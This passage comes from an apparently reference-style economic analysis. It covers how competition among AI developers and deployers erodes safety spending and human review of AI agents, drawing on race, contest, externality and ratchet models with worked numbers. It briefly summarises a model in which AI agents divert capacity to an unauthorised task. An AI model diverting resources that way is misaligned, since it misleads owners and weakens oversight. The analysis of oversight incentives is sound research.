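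Counting losers' errors has the opposite effect if those errors hurt only the loser. Suppose each of the two teams also loses 0.25 × (1 − s) from its own errors, whether or not it wins. The loss from cutting safety then rises from 1/2 to 3/4 per unit, and both teams choose s = 0.75. This assumption is more natural for a company whose coding agent deletes its files, because the company loses the files whatever its market position.

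Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is no worse than losing to a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about states and superintelligence, drops this assumption and gives a disaster a payoff of −C, where a safe win is worth 1. In the 2013 model, this payoff raises the loss from cutting safety to (1 + C)/n, and the equilibrium becomes s = μ(1 + C)/(en). With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose full safety once C reaches 1, and five teams do so once C reaches 4. A team that fears disaster more than defeat may therefore not cut safety at all.

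In Roussel and colleagues' own model, each state can only pause, which carries no risk, or race, which carries a 15% risk of disaster if it wins. By their formulas, when two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, a mutual pause is stable once C exceeds about 1.6. They argue that this two-way choice is closer to how governments decide, and expect that a third option, continuing development with more safety, would be rational only under very specific conditions.

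In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call a strong assumption. In their version a lead only improves the odds of winning, and the original results return as decisiveness, or how strongly a lead affects those odds, grows without limit.

Finally, all teams choose once, at the same time, so none can respond if a rival cuts safety, or hold back on condition that the rival does too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms choose their speed at every date, racing and restraint can both be equilibria.

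## Competition for market share: when review falls to zero and when it settles

Most companies that sell AI services divide a market rather than race for a single prize. A company that reviews more and works more slowly loses some customers to faster rivals. The small model below adds the oversight share to such a market. It is an illustration made for this reference, not a published result.

The market is worth V a year, and n equal deployers compete for it. A deployer with autonomy a works at speed 1 + ga, so g is the extra speed it would gain by dropping all review. Its share of the market is

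(1 + ga)ʳ ÷ the sum of (1 + ga)ʳ over all deployers

The exponent r is decisiveness. If one of two companies is twice as fast as the other, it gets 67% of the market at r = 1, 80% at r = 2 and 94% at r = 4. Decisiveness is probably high where customers can switch suppliers in an afternoon and low where they sign multi-year contracts.

Unreviewed actions do harm worth ha + La²/2. Here h is the harm rate of the first actions that go unreviewed, and L measures how fast that rate grows as more of them do. The lone deployer's cost model has a harm term of the same shape, with L equal to 2βh. The deployer bears a fraction φ (phi) of the harm, and the rest is external harm, which falls on other people. Its profit is

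V × share − φ(ha + La²/2)

Review takes time but costs no money, and reviewers catch every error.

### The condition for an equilibrium

Suppose all deployers have the same autonomy a, and one of them raises its own by a tiny amount ε. Its speed grows by the proportion gε/(1 + ga), and its strength in the contest, which is speed to the power r, grows by r times that. If nothing else changed, its market share of 1/n would grow in the same proportion. But its extra strength also raises the total by which all shares are divided, and this takes back 1/n of the gain, leaving a fraction (n − 1)/n. Per unit of autonomy, the deployer therefore gains revenue of Vrg(n − 1)/(n²(1 + ga)) and bears extra harm of φ(h + La). It stops cutting review when the two are equal:

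Vrg(n − 1)/(n²(1 + ga)) = φ(h + La)

The left side falls as a rises, because the same increase in speed is a smaller proportion of a higher speed. The right side rises with a, so the two sides can cross at most once, which leaves three regimes.

| Regime | When it holds |
|---|---|
| Full review (a = 0) | Vrg(n − 1)/n² is at most φh |
| No review (a = 1) | Vrg(n − 1)/(n²(1 + g)) is at least φ(h + L) |
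| Intermediate equilibrium | In all other cases |

A firm therefore keeps full review only if the first action it leaves unreviewed would do enough harm to outweigh the customers gained, and it drops review entirely only if the last action it still reviews would do too little harm unreviewed to justify the delay.

### Worked cases

Let V = 10, n = 2, g = 1, h = 0 and L = 5. The condition simplifies to a(1 + a) = r/(2φ). Each company would earn 5 with full review.

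| Decisiveness, r | Fraction of harm borne, φ | Autonomy, a | Oversight share, s | Profit of each company | Harm done by each company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 4.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 4.05 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 4.38 | 2.50 |

Doubling decisiveness cuts the oversight share from 0.63 to 0.38, and at r = 4 the share falls to zero. Review also disappears at r = 1 if each company bears only a quarter of the harm it causes. Companies then lose little by dropping review because others bear most of the damage.

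Neither company reviews everything in any of these cases, because the first unreviewed actions are harmless when h = 0. With h = 3, both companies review everything at r = 1 and settle at an autonomy of 0.22 at r = 2.

The oversight share can reach zero here because a company keeps its revenue whatever damage its agents do, and because the harm from the last unreviewed action is finite. In the 2013 race, safety stayed above zero because a winner with no safety was certain to fail. Similarly, if the last few actions a company left unreviewed included some that could bankrupt it, the harm rate would climb steeply near a = 1, and the company would keep reviewing those actions even in a very decisive market.

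How speed responds to review matters as much. The agent in the previous section that waited nine minutes for each review gained most of its tenfold speedup from dropping the last reviews. For that agent, with r = 1, φ = 1 and the same V, n, h and L, both companies drop review altogether. If speed instead rose tenfold in a straight line as review fell (g = 9), they would settle at an autonomy of 0.65. Companies are therefore less likely to settle at an intermediate level of review when work has to wait for each review.

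In this model, when one company cuts review, its rival has little reason to cut in response. With r = 1 and φ = 1, a company's best response is an autonomy of about 0.36 if its rival reviews everything, 0.37 in equilibrium and about 0.36 if its rival reviews nothing. A faster rival has more customers to lose, but a given gain in speed counts for less against it, and the two effects nearly cancel.

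Companies that bear different shares of the harm they cause also settle at different levels of autonomy. Suppose one company bears all the harm it causes and the other bears only a quarter. The first settles at an autonomy of 0.36 and the second at 0.98. The first keeps 41% of the market and does not copy its rival, which takes the rest. This result would be weaker if a company that fell far enough behind had to close.

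The equilibrium condition covers only tiny changes in review, so it can mislead when there are many deployers and decisiveness is high. With n = 5 and r = 6.25, the condition implies no review, and each company would then lose 0.5 a year. Any one of them could instead return to full review, give up almost all its customers and earn about 0.03, so no equilibrium with equal oversight shares exists. In the cases worked out above, large changes don't raise profit either.

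### What the deployers would choose together

If all deployers must use the same oversight share, each gets V/n whatever that share is, so the coordinated level is full review, as in the 2013 race. At r = 2 and φ = 1, competition leaves each of two companies 0.95 a year worse off than full review would.

Full review is the coordinated level only because the model assumes that review costs no money and that a faster industry sells no more than a slow one. Suppose instead that dropping all review saves a company 1 in reviewers' wages, and dropping part of it saves in proportion. With φ = 1 and L = 5, the companies would then agree on an autonomy of 0.2, where the harm from one more unreviewed action equals the wages it saves. A lone deployer would choose the same level. Two competitors at r = 1 would choose 0.53, of which 0.20 is efficient and 0.33 is due to competition.

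If the saving from less review were 5 or more, firms that coordinated would also choose no review, and competition would change nothing. Extra demand from faster service would also raise the level of autonomy that coordinating firms choose. Estimating how much review is lost to competition therefore requires estimating what review costs.

### The number of rivals

In a fixed market, adding competitors can weaken the incentive to cut review. The condition depends on n through (n − 1)/n², which is 1/4 for two deployers and only 4/25 for five. Each of five companies has a small share, and a slightly larger share brings in little money. If newcomers enlarge the market, say to V = 5n, the money at stake for each company stays the same, and adding competitors strengthens the incentive instead. The table uses r = 1 and φ = 1.

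| Deployers, n | Autonomy if V = 10 | Autonomy if V = 5n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The V = 10 column rests on the unstated assumption that a company with a fifth of the market does as much harm at a given autonomy as one with half of it. If harm instead shrinks in proportion to a company's business, L falls from 5 to 2 as the number of companies rises from two to five. Autonomy is then 0.52, the same as if the market had grown. For coding agents that occasionally delete a customer's files, harm probably scales with the number of customers, so more rivals mean less review. The V = 10 column better fits a single large failure that a deployer of any size could cause.

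*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds a similar split in a model where laboratories choose what share of their computing power to devote to research that makes AI more capable. If the industry's total danger does not depend on the number of laboratories, each new laboratory leads all of them to raise that share. If each laboratory adds a fixed danger of its own, the share can fall as laboratories join, though total risk still rises in the paper's calibrated cases. Similarly, in the illustrative model with V = 10, each company reviews more when there are five companies than when there are two, but their combined harm rises from 0.67 to 0.81.

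Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the more surprising conclusion that danger is greatest with two rivals. His is the most similar published model to the illustration. For AI, he describes the choice variable as a measure of what the AI may do independently, which is close to autonomy but is a level rather than a fraction of actions. Players divide a prize by the same rule as above, with a decisiveness parameter, and the same term (n − 1)/n² appears in his equilibrium condition.

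The danger here differs from that in the illustrative market, where a careful company avoids some harm by staying careful. An unknown threshold separates safe levels from fatal ones, and if any player crosses it, a catastrophe hits everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the highest level chosen. A player below that level gains strength by moving up to it and adds no danger, so all players end up at the same level, even if some care much less about winning. The player who cares most about winning determines how low that level can be.

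In Polborn's example, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as the prize is good. With two rivals, the chance of a catastrophe in the least risky equilibrium is 6.7% when decisiveness is 3 and 42% when it is 30. With five rivals, his formula gives 4.5% and 32%, but these figures are too low because the formula only rules out gains from tiny changes, and at those levels a player would gain from a larger one. Checking changes of every size raises the figures to 4.7% and 38%, so two rivals remain the worst case in this example.

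The least risky equilibrium is not the only one. Dropping all restraint is always an equilibrium too, because only the highest level any player chooses matters, so a player gains nothing by holding back once another has done so. Polborn relies on the argument that players would naturally coordinate on the best equilibrium.

### When a lead only improves the odds

The illustrative model treats decisiveness as a property of a market. In a race with one winner, it measures how much luck matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the 2013 model to two states that race to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system, but let the weaker performer sometimes win. A state whose performance, meaning capability minus safety, is higher by d wins with probability

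1/(1 + exp(−md))

where m is decisiveness and exp is the exponential function. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss.

When neither state knows any capability, including its own, the safety level becomes

s = μ/(2eD), with D = (2/(mμ)) × ln((1 + exp(mμ))/2) − 1

where e is enmity, as before, and the maximum is still 1. D rises from 0 towards 1 as decisiveness grows, and D = 1 gives the 2013 formula for two teams. The next table works out the formula for μ = 1 and e = 1.

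| Decisiveness, m | Chance that a lead of 0.5 wins | Safety level chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1 |
| 3 | 82% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.58 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.50 |

When m is below about 2.4, luck matters so much that neither state gives up any safety. As m rises above that, safety falls gradually towards the 2013 value of 0.5.

The difference is greatest when states are evenly matched and know it. In the 2013 model, they give up almost all safety. When luck also affects the race, a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by only m/4 per unit. Balancing that gain against the added danger gives s = 2/(em). At e = 1, each state chooses s = 0.2 if m is 10 and s = 0.4 if m is 5. So safety in a race between equals falls to its minimum only if the slightest lead decides the race.

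Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that disaster risk rises with decisiveness, except where the risk is zero, when states know nothing about capabilities or know only their own. When states know each other's capabilities, they prove only that risk is higher if the outcome is certain than if it is pure luck. In their simulations of this case, risk climbs steeply, then declines slightly once m passes 20.

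Luck also changes whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous. With μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. As in the 2013 model, the danger comes from close matches when capabilities are public, and from weak states when each state knows only its own capability. In a close match, the gain from cutting safety falls in proportion to m, but a modest fall in m hardly changes a weak state's position. The 2013 model, in which m is infinite, could not show this reversal. At these values its formulas put both risks at about 49%, so the extra danger of public knowledge must almost vanish again as m keeps growing.

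The paper's historical cases are weaker evidence than its mathematics. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built missiles quickly instead of conceding. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a case of a state that thinks it is behind and takes risks because it cannot see its rival's true capability. But the missile figures do not measure safety.

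The atomic bomb is closer to the model. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published their results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was possible. The United States spent heavily and later went ahead with its first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it could ignite the atmosphere. The growing certainty fits the theory, but the United States also entered the war between 1940 and 1942.

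Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI companies, so *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* infers it. The paper assumes that three racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then finds the decisiveness that would make them do so. At that modest level, finishing a month before two rivals would raise a laboratory's chance of the prize from 33% to about 35%. This is enough to get the laboratories through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months if one rule bound them all.

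In that model, the contest for the prize explains most of the extra danger when it is removed first, but its share depends on the assumptions. Removing it before the shared hazard closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk if full-speed development carries a 75% risk, and 69% if it carries a 25% risk. Averaged over both orders of removal, the figures are 65% and 44%. The paper also attributes to the contest any racing that its other causes cannot explain, so racing out of habit or overconfidence would be counted as an effect of the contest.

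### Entry and the reasons to keep racing

A company's choice of oversight also depends on its budget. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first, and safety lowers the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that affects everyone. The division of resources can stand for an oversight share if the same budget funds both the people who review an AI system's work and the engineers who speed it up.

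When more firms divide the same total resources, they shift towards speed, which brings AGI sooner and raises the chance that it ends in catastrophe. This is the opposite of Polborn's earlier result. In his 2025 model, loosening restrictions uses no resources, and risk depends only on the most reckless player. In the 2026 model, firms have to take the resources for speed from safety. This disagreement and the two columns for V = 10 and V = 5n suggest that no general rule links the number of rivals to the level of oversight. The effect of adding a rival depends on how the prize, the harm and the resources change when it enters.

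Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms still race. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

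Suppose, as an invented example, that safe AGI is worth 20 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Building AGI then has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100, or −16. If a rival builds it instead, the firm faces the same risk without the prize, for an expected value of −30. Each firm therefore prefers to win, although all would be better off if nobody built AGI, which would give each firm 0.

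The reasoning applies only when a firm cannot avoid the harm by leaving the race. In the illustrative market, a company harmed only by its own errors can escape a loss by restoring review or closing, so competition cannot keep it unprofitable for long. The reasoning also requires that rivals would go ahead anyway, at the same level of danger. If a firm's withdrawal would slow its rivals or make them more cautious, it has a reason to withdraw that the example leaves out, and the paper finds that a firm can sometimes benefit from a credible commitment to move more slowly.

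In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses once the number of firms passes a critical value. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources can make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because each can then spend more on safety as well as on speed. This would mean that a company with little competition might spend part of a windfall on human reviewers, while one in a crowded race would not.

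Competing firms can also deploy later than they would if they cooperated. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that choose when to deploy an AI system, and compares their choices with the dates that would maximise their joint profit. A first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. But firms may also deploy too late, because each would rather learn from a rival's experiment than run its own. If dropping an approval gate is a similar experiment, some deployers will keep the gate until a competitor has tried working without it.

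## Harm that falls on others

A company with no competitors can still review too little if other people bear some of the harm from its mistakes. In the illustrative market, both companies stopped reviewing when φ, the fraction of the harm that each bore itself, was a quarter. But they were also competing for customers, so that case does not isolate the effect of external harm.

Suppose instead that one company serves the whole market. As before, an autonomy of a saves it a in reviewers' wages and does harm worth 5a²/2. Balancing the wages saved on the last action against the extra harm the company has to bear gives

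a = 1/(5φ)

A company that bears all the harm chooses an autonomy of 0.2, one that bears half chooses 0.4, and one that bears a quarter chooses 0.8. At 0.8, the company saves 0.8 in wages and causes harm worth 1.6, of which other people bear 1.2. External harm therefore lowers the baseline of oversight from which competition starts, but this is not competitive erosion because no rival is involved.

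An agreement among deployers does nothing for bystanders, but it would help if the harm fell on other deployers. Suppose each accident makes customers distrust the whole industry, so that n companies share the harm from every error equally. Each company then bears 1/n of the harm it causes and chooses a = n/5.

| Companies | Autonomy each chooses | Wages saved minus harm borne, per company | The same if all agree on 0.2 |
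|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.1 |

In this table, oversight falls with each company that joins, because each one takes into account a smaller share of the damage it causes. This happens even though the companies don't take customers from each other and speed plays no part.

### Replacing workers: a close parallel

*The AI Layoff Trap* models this kind of problem for firms that replace workers with AI. Each of n identical firms chooses its automation rate, and laid-off workers spend less, including on the industry's own products. Because the firms sell at one market price, they share this loss equally, whichever firm laid off the workers.

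Let b be the wage cost a firm saves on each automated task, y the spending the industry loses, and k the rate at which tasks become harder to automate as the firm goes on. A firm that looks only at its own profit counts y/n of the lost spending and stops at the rate (b − y/n)/k. If the firms chose one rate together, they would count all of y and stop at (b − y)/k. The difference is

y(1 − 1/n)/k

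which grows with the number of firms. A monopolist gets the rate right, since the whole loss falls on it.

In the paper's example, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, so b is 0.7 of a wage. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income and spend half of their income on the industry's products, so y is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35 of a wage. Compared with the rate the firms would choose together, each firm automates at twice that rate when there are a very large number of firms and 1.5 times that rate when there are two. The parameters are not estimates for any industry.

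The firm's rate is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is the best choice whatever its rivals do. Rivals' layoffs reduce a firm's revenue by an amount that its own choice cannot change, so they do not affect which rate is most profitable. For the same reason, neither foresight nor a shared wish for restraint changes any firm's most profitable rate.

When all tasks are equally easy to automate, the choice becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are two firms, b is 0.3 and y is 0.5. Automating a task saves a firm 0.3 and reduces its revenue by only 0.25, so each firm automates everything. Once both have done so, each is 0.2 worse off per task than if neither had. Workers also lose their wages, so both owners and workers end up worse off.

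In a contest, a company's best choice can depend on its rivals. In the illustrative market with two companies, a decisiveness of 4 and no external harm, a company does best with an autonomy of 0.59 if its rival reviews everything, and with an autonomy of 1 if its rival reviews nothing. A company that can count on its rival to keep reviewing therefore has reason to keep some review itself. At a decisiveness of 1, this dependence almost disappears.

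*The AI Layoff Trap* also compares remedies, and the formula explains their ranking. A tax on profits does not change the most profitable rate of automation, because it shrinks every possible profit by the same percentage. A basic income does not change it either, because it raises spending by a fixed sum. Giving workers shares in the firms narrows the gap but cannot normally close it. A tax on each automated task closes it if the tax equals the part of y that the firm ignores. If review follows the same pattern, a measure will work only if it changes what the last unreviewed action costs the deployer, as liability for damage would.

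Whether firms automate too much or too little depends on whether automation harms or benefits others. If laid-off workers found better-paid jobs, automation would raise spending, each firm would capture only part of the gain, and firms would automate too little. Similarly, a deployer that removes an approval gate shows its rivals whether the gate was needed. If that information is worth more than the harm the removal does to others, deployers would review too much. The worker-replacement model does not show which effect is larger for AI agents.

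### Whether firms verify too little

Catalini and colleagues apply the argument to verification. In their model, a firm verifies a piece of AI work only if the check costs less than its budget for that kind of task. A check costs more when the expert's wage is higher or mistakes take longer to surface, and less when reviewers have more experience. The *verifiable share* is the fraction of deployed AI work that firms can afford to check. It resembles the oversight share, but it follows from costs and budgets, and no firm chooses it directly.

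In these models, the resulting harm is the amount of AI work multiplied by the fraction that nobody reliably verifies and by how far the AI systems have departed from what people intended. If firms deploy 1,000 units of AI work, cannot reliably verify 40% of it, and the systems have departed from people's intentions by 10%, the harm is 40 units. Tripling the amount of work while the other two factors stay the same triples the harm to 120.

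The undersupply result comes from a short extension. Verification by one deployer also creates precedents, tools and safety knowledge that others can use. Each deployer bears the whole cost of its own effort but counts only a fraction of the harm it prevents, much like φ in the illustrative market. In an invented example, each extra unit of effort prevents harm worth 8, and the marginal cost of effort is twice the current level. The best level is then 4, but a deployer that counts a quarter of the harm stops at 1, and one that counts none does no verification.

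The formula is less convincing than the conclusion. It describes countless tiny deployers whose combined effort determines how much anyone can verify. No single deployer could noticeably change that total, so none would have a reason to contribute even if it were liable for all the harm. The fraction alone can determine how much a deployer contributes only if its effort also protects its own work. Catalini and colleagues describe their extensions as a sketch and promise a full formal treatment later.

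Pinter, by contrast, finds that firms may already buy enough verification or too much, because wages rise when all of them verify more. Higher wages by themselves only move money from owners to workers, and the welfare of both groups counts. The harm comes from how the AI agents respond. Part of an agent's reward depends on its firm's profit, and higher wages make useful AI work less profitable at the margin, so the agent diverts more capacity to its unauthorised task than the owner expected when paying for the checks. Any common danger, however, pushes firms towards buying too little verification, because each firm is too small to affect the danger and ignores the benefit of reducing it.

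The result is clearer if all firms buy slightly less AI capacity and spend the saving on verification. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful work stays the same to a first approximation and firms have no reason to raise wages. The agents divert less, the common danger falls, and human welfare rises. Here firms coordinate on how much AI they install as well as how closely they watch it.

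The two models differ in three assumptions. Catalini and colleagues take wages and verification budgets as given, which removes the effect that makes firms overspend in Pinter's model. They also let one firm's verification add to what others know, whereas in Pinter's model each owner's checks affect others only through prices and the common danger. Finally, deployers in their model can push most of the harm onto outsiders, while Pinter's owners lose useful output whenever their own agents misbehave. A company whose agent wastes the company's computing budget is closer to Pinter's model, and one whose agent leaks other people's data is closer to that of Catalini and colleagues.

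The wage effect also depends on timing. Pinter shows that, for investment in AI capacity, it disappears if firms must commit to hiring before the agents divide up their capacity, but the effects of the common danger remain.

### Providers and the firms that build on their models

Competition can push firms to spend more on safety than is best for them as a group. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several rival firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer chatbot. The provider and the firms each choose how much data to collect for safety training. When the chatbot causes an accident, such as by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the firm running it loses money through penalties or a damaged reputation.

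Because accidents raise a firm's cost per customer, safety works like any other way of cutting costs. A safer firm can sell more, partly at its rivals' expense. Take two firms whose products are moderately close substitutes and whose costs, accidents included, are 0.4 per unit. Safety training that costs 25 would lower this to 0.3. With a market size of 1,000, and leaving out the fee for using the model, Tsoy's profit formula gives these results for one firm:

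| | Rival does not invest | Rival invests |
|---|---|---|
| Does not invest | 57.6 | 51.4 |
| Invests | 61.0 | 53.4 |

Each firm earns more by investing, whatever its rival does, so both invest and earn 53.4, although both would earn 57.6 if neither did. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, but the firms end up with more safety than would maximise their joint profit. Their customers may well be better off, since lower costs lead the firms to sell more at lower prices.

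Tsoy's model produces this result because safety training does not slow a firm down or make its product less useful, and because firms bear the losses from accidents themselves. In the illustrative market, by contrast, review slows firms down. If customers noticed most errors and blamed the company responsible, competition could raise the oversight share, at least for work in which review does not delay the result. Competition gives firms no such incentive when customers never see the errors or the errors hurt somebody else. The model covers only modest errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks.

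A provider's safety training helps every firm that uses its model, but the provider earns money only through the fees it negotiates, and the firms keep part of the gain. In a simplified example, if an improvement is worth 10 to the firms in total and bargaining gives the provider half, the provider would refuse to spend 7 on it. Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little for this reason. Only the provider can do this safety work efficiently for everyone, which suggests that downstream firms might have to review outputs that a better model would have got right.

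### Separating the contest from the shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models both forces at once. Each of its three laboratories chooses a research share, which can stand in for autonomy only because raising it speeds up the laboratory, as skipping review speeds up a deployer. The "takeoff period" runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. It lasts 18 months when the laboratories race and 69 months when they follow a common rule.

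Each laboratory counts only its own stake in avoiding a catastrophe, so harm to the other two is external. The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, and the common rule is the research share that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff.

The model's results depend on how much a month of delay reduces the danger. The model adds the monthly risks into a cumulative hazard H, which gives a chance of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H). When that chance is 75%, lowering H by 0.083 reduces it by about two percentage points. Delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime, but it also adds months of exposure at each level of capability.

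Under a common rule, the laboratories accept another month of delay if it lowers H by at least 0.0025, or 0.25%, the monthly rate at which they discount later rewards. A racing laboratory also loses some of its chance at the prize, equivalent to another 2.5% a month, so it would need a reduction of 2.75% if it counted the whole danger. Because it counts only a third of the danger, it needs three times that reduction, or about 8.3%. The table shows what happens in the paper's model when each force is removed. The length in the second row comes from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

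| Case | Fall in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, each counts a third of the danger | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, each counts all the danger its research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, each counts a third of the danger | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

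Removing the contest first accounts for 91% of the distance to the common rule. If the laboratories first take into account all the danger they add, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the distance. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every reason to hurry, including the prize.

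The same thing happens with oversight in the illustrative market. Suppose two companies share the harm from all errors equally, with a decisiveness of 1 and a wage saving of 1 from dropping all review. They settle at an autonomy of 0.92. They would choose 0.4 without the contest, 0.53 if each counted all the harm it did, and 0.2 if they decided together. Removing the contest accounts for 72% of the gap between 0.92 and 0.2 if it is done before making each company count all the harm, and about 45% if it is done after. The claim that competition causes most of the loss of review therefore has no definite meaning without specifying what happens to the external harm.

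The results also depend on the assumed level of danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when it is removed first but only 20% when it is removed second. Averaged over the two orders, the uncounted danger explains more of the race than the contest does. The common rule is also less extreme, with a research share of 0.72% and a 3.8% chance of catastrophe.

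The 75% and the 18 months are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures describe a scenario. If the danger at full speed is below about 11.8%, no strength of competition can make the laboratories in the model race at the assumed speed. The paper cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but it remains unclear whether the model fits the world that most researchers expect. The model also can't be fitted if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because the danger per month is then so high that going faster is safer.

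Spending on safety research, a closer analogue of oversight than the research share, stays at 5% of computing power in these cases. When the paper raises it to 25% for every laboratory, the racers give up some of the added safety to go faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety spending. If reviewers at a deployer play a similar role, requiring the deployer to employ more of them could lead it to take more risk elsewhere.

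### One laboratory's restraint, and shared findings

A laboratory cannot achieve the coordinated pace by slowing down alone. The next table shows what *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* predicts if one of the three laboratories slows down and the other two respond in their own best interest.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three follow the same rule |
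|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In every row, a rule followed by only one laboratory achieves less than a third of what it would if all of them followed it. Most of this gain comes from the laboratory's own withdrawal. If it cut its research to 0.06% and the others stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe under the paper's hazard formula would be about 61%, so the rivals' slower pace lowers it by only another four percentage points.

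The rivals slow down because they are now far ahead of one competitor and gain less from extending that lead. The paper shows that the response to small changes depends on the size of the prize. Rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what a laboratory keeps without it, and speed up if it is small. With three laboratories, the dividing line is a prize worth three times what a laboratory keeps without it. The scenario assumes exactly this value, so a small act of restraint has almost no effect on the other laboratories. In the worker-replacement model, rivals never respond.

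A laboratory could also lose its reason to race if it had no way to get ahead. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier. A discovery would then help them all reach the goal sooner by the same amount, without changing any laboratory's chance of winning the prize.

On a shared frontier, the shared danger also stops distorting the choice. With separate frontiers, a laboratory that speeds up gains a whole month for itself but counts only a third of the danger. On a shared frontier, its extra research moves the common date by only a third as much, so its benefit also falls to a third. Each laboratory then weighs benefit against danger as the three would together, and in the paper's model they settle at the coordinated pace, with an average research share of 0.06%.

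Actual open-source releases would fall short of this. The publisher has a lead during any delay before publication, laboratories can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use published findings too. The paper leaves out foreign rivals, and its calculation does not include misuse by people who download a powerful model.

The result is also hard to apply to review. Deployers can publish a discovery about how to build better AI, but they cannot share the speed they gain by skipping approvals, because a rival has to skip its own approvals to match it. Sharing could weaken the contest only where the gain comes from something transferable, such as a tool that makes checking faster. A deployer that published such a tool would speed up its rivals' reviews too, and would give up the lead the tool had brought.

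## Choices made over time: erosion, restraint and more than one outcome

In most of the models so far, each deployer chooses once. In practice, a company can add or remove approval gates every week and watch what its rivals do. One company's cut in oversight may then prompt another's. But a company that expects its rival to respond this way has less reason to cut oversight in the first place.

### When one cut leads to another

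A *ratchet* is a series of cuts in oversight in which each company responds to the other's last cut. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might slide away from full safety in this way. The table shows a ratchet in the illustrative market, where two companies bear all the harm they cause (V = 10, g = 1, h = 0 and L = 5). Both start at full review, then take turns switching to the oversight share that earns them the most against the other's current share.

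| Oversight share | Decisiveness 1 | Decisiveness 2 | Decisiveness 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies at the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Company A after its first cut | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Company B after its first cut | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Company A after its second cut | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.005 |
| Company B after its second cut | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

At a decisiveness of 1, the companies again barely influence each other. At a decisiveness of 4, B would have stopped at an oversight level of 0.41 against a careful rival, but A's cut brings B down to 0.09.

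The difference is the *slope* of the best response, meaning how far a company's best oversight share moves for each unit of change in its rival's. A cut spreads only if the slope is positive. The slope is large if a rival's cut makes it much more profitable for the company to cut too, and small if each further cut quickly becomes less profitable. In the illustrative market, a higher L makes harm rise faster as oversight falls, which reduces the slope.

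Suppose the slope is a constant m for both companies, and one of them cuts its share by 0.1 for a reason of its own, such as cheaper insurance against errors. The rival follows with a cut of 0.1m, the first company responds with another 0.1m², and so on. In total the first company cuts 0.1/(1 − m²) and the rival m times as much. Their shares end up 0.13 and 0.07 lower if m is 0.5, and 0.53 and 0.47 lower if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, each response is at least as large as the cut that prompted it, and the process stops only at the floor.

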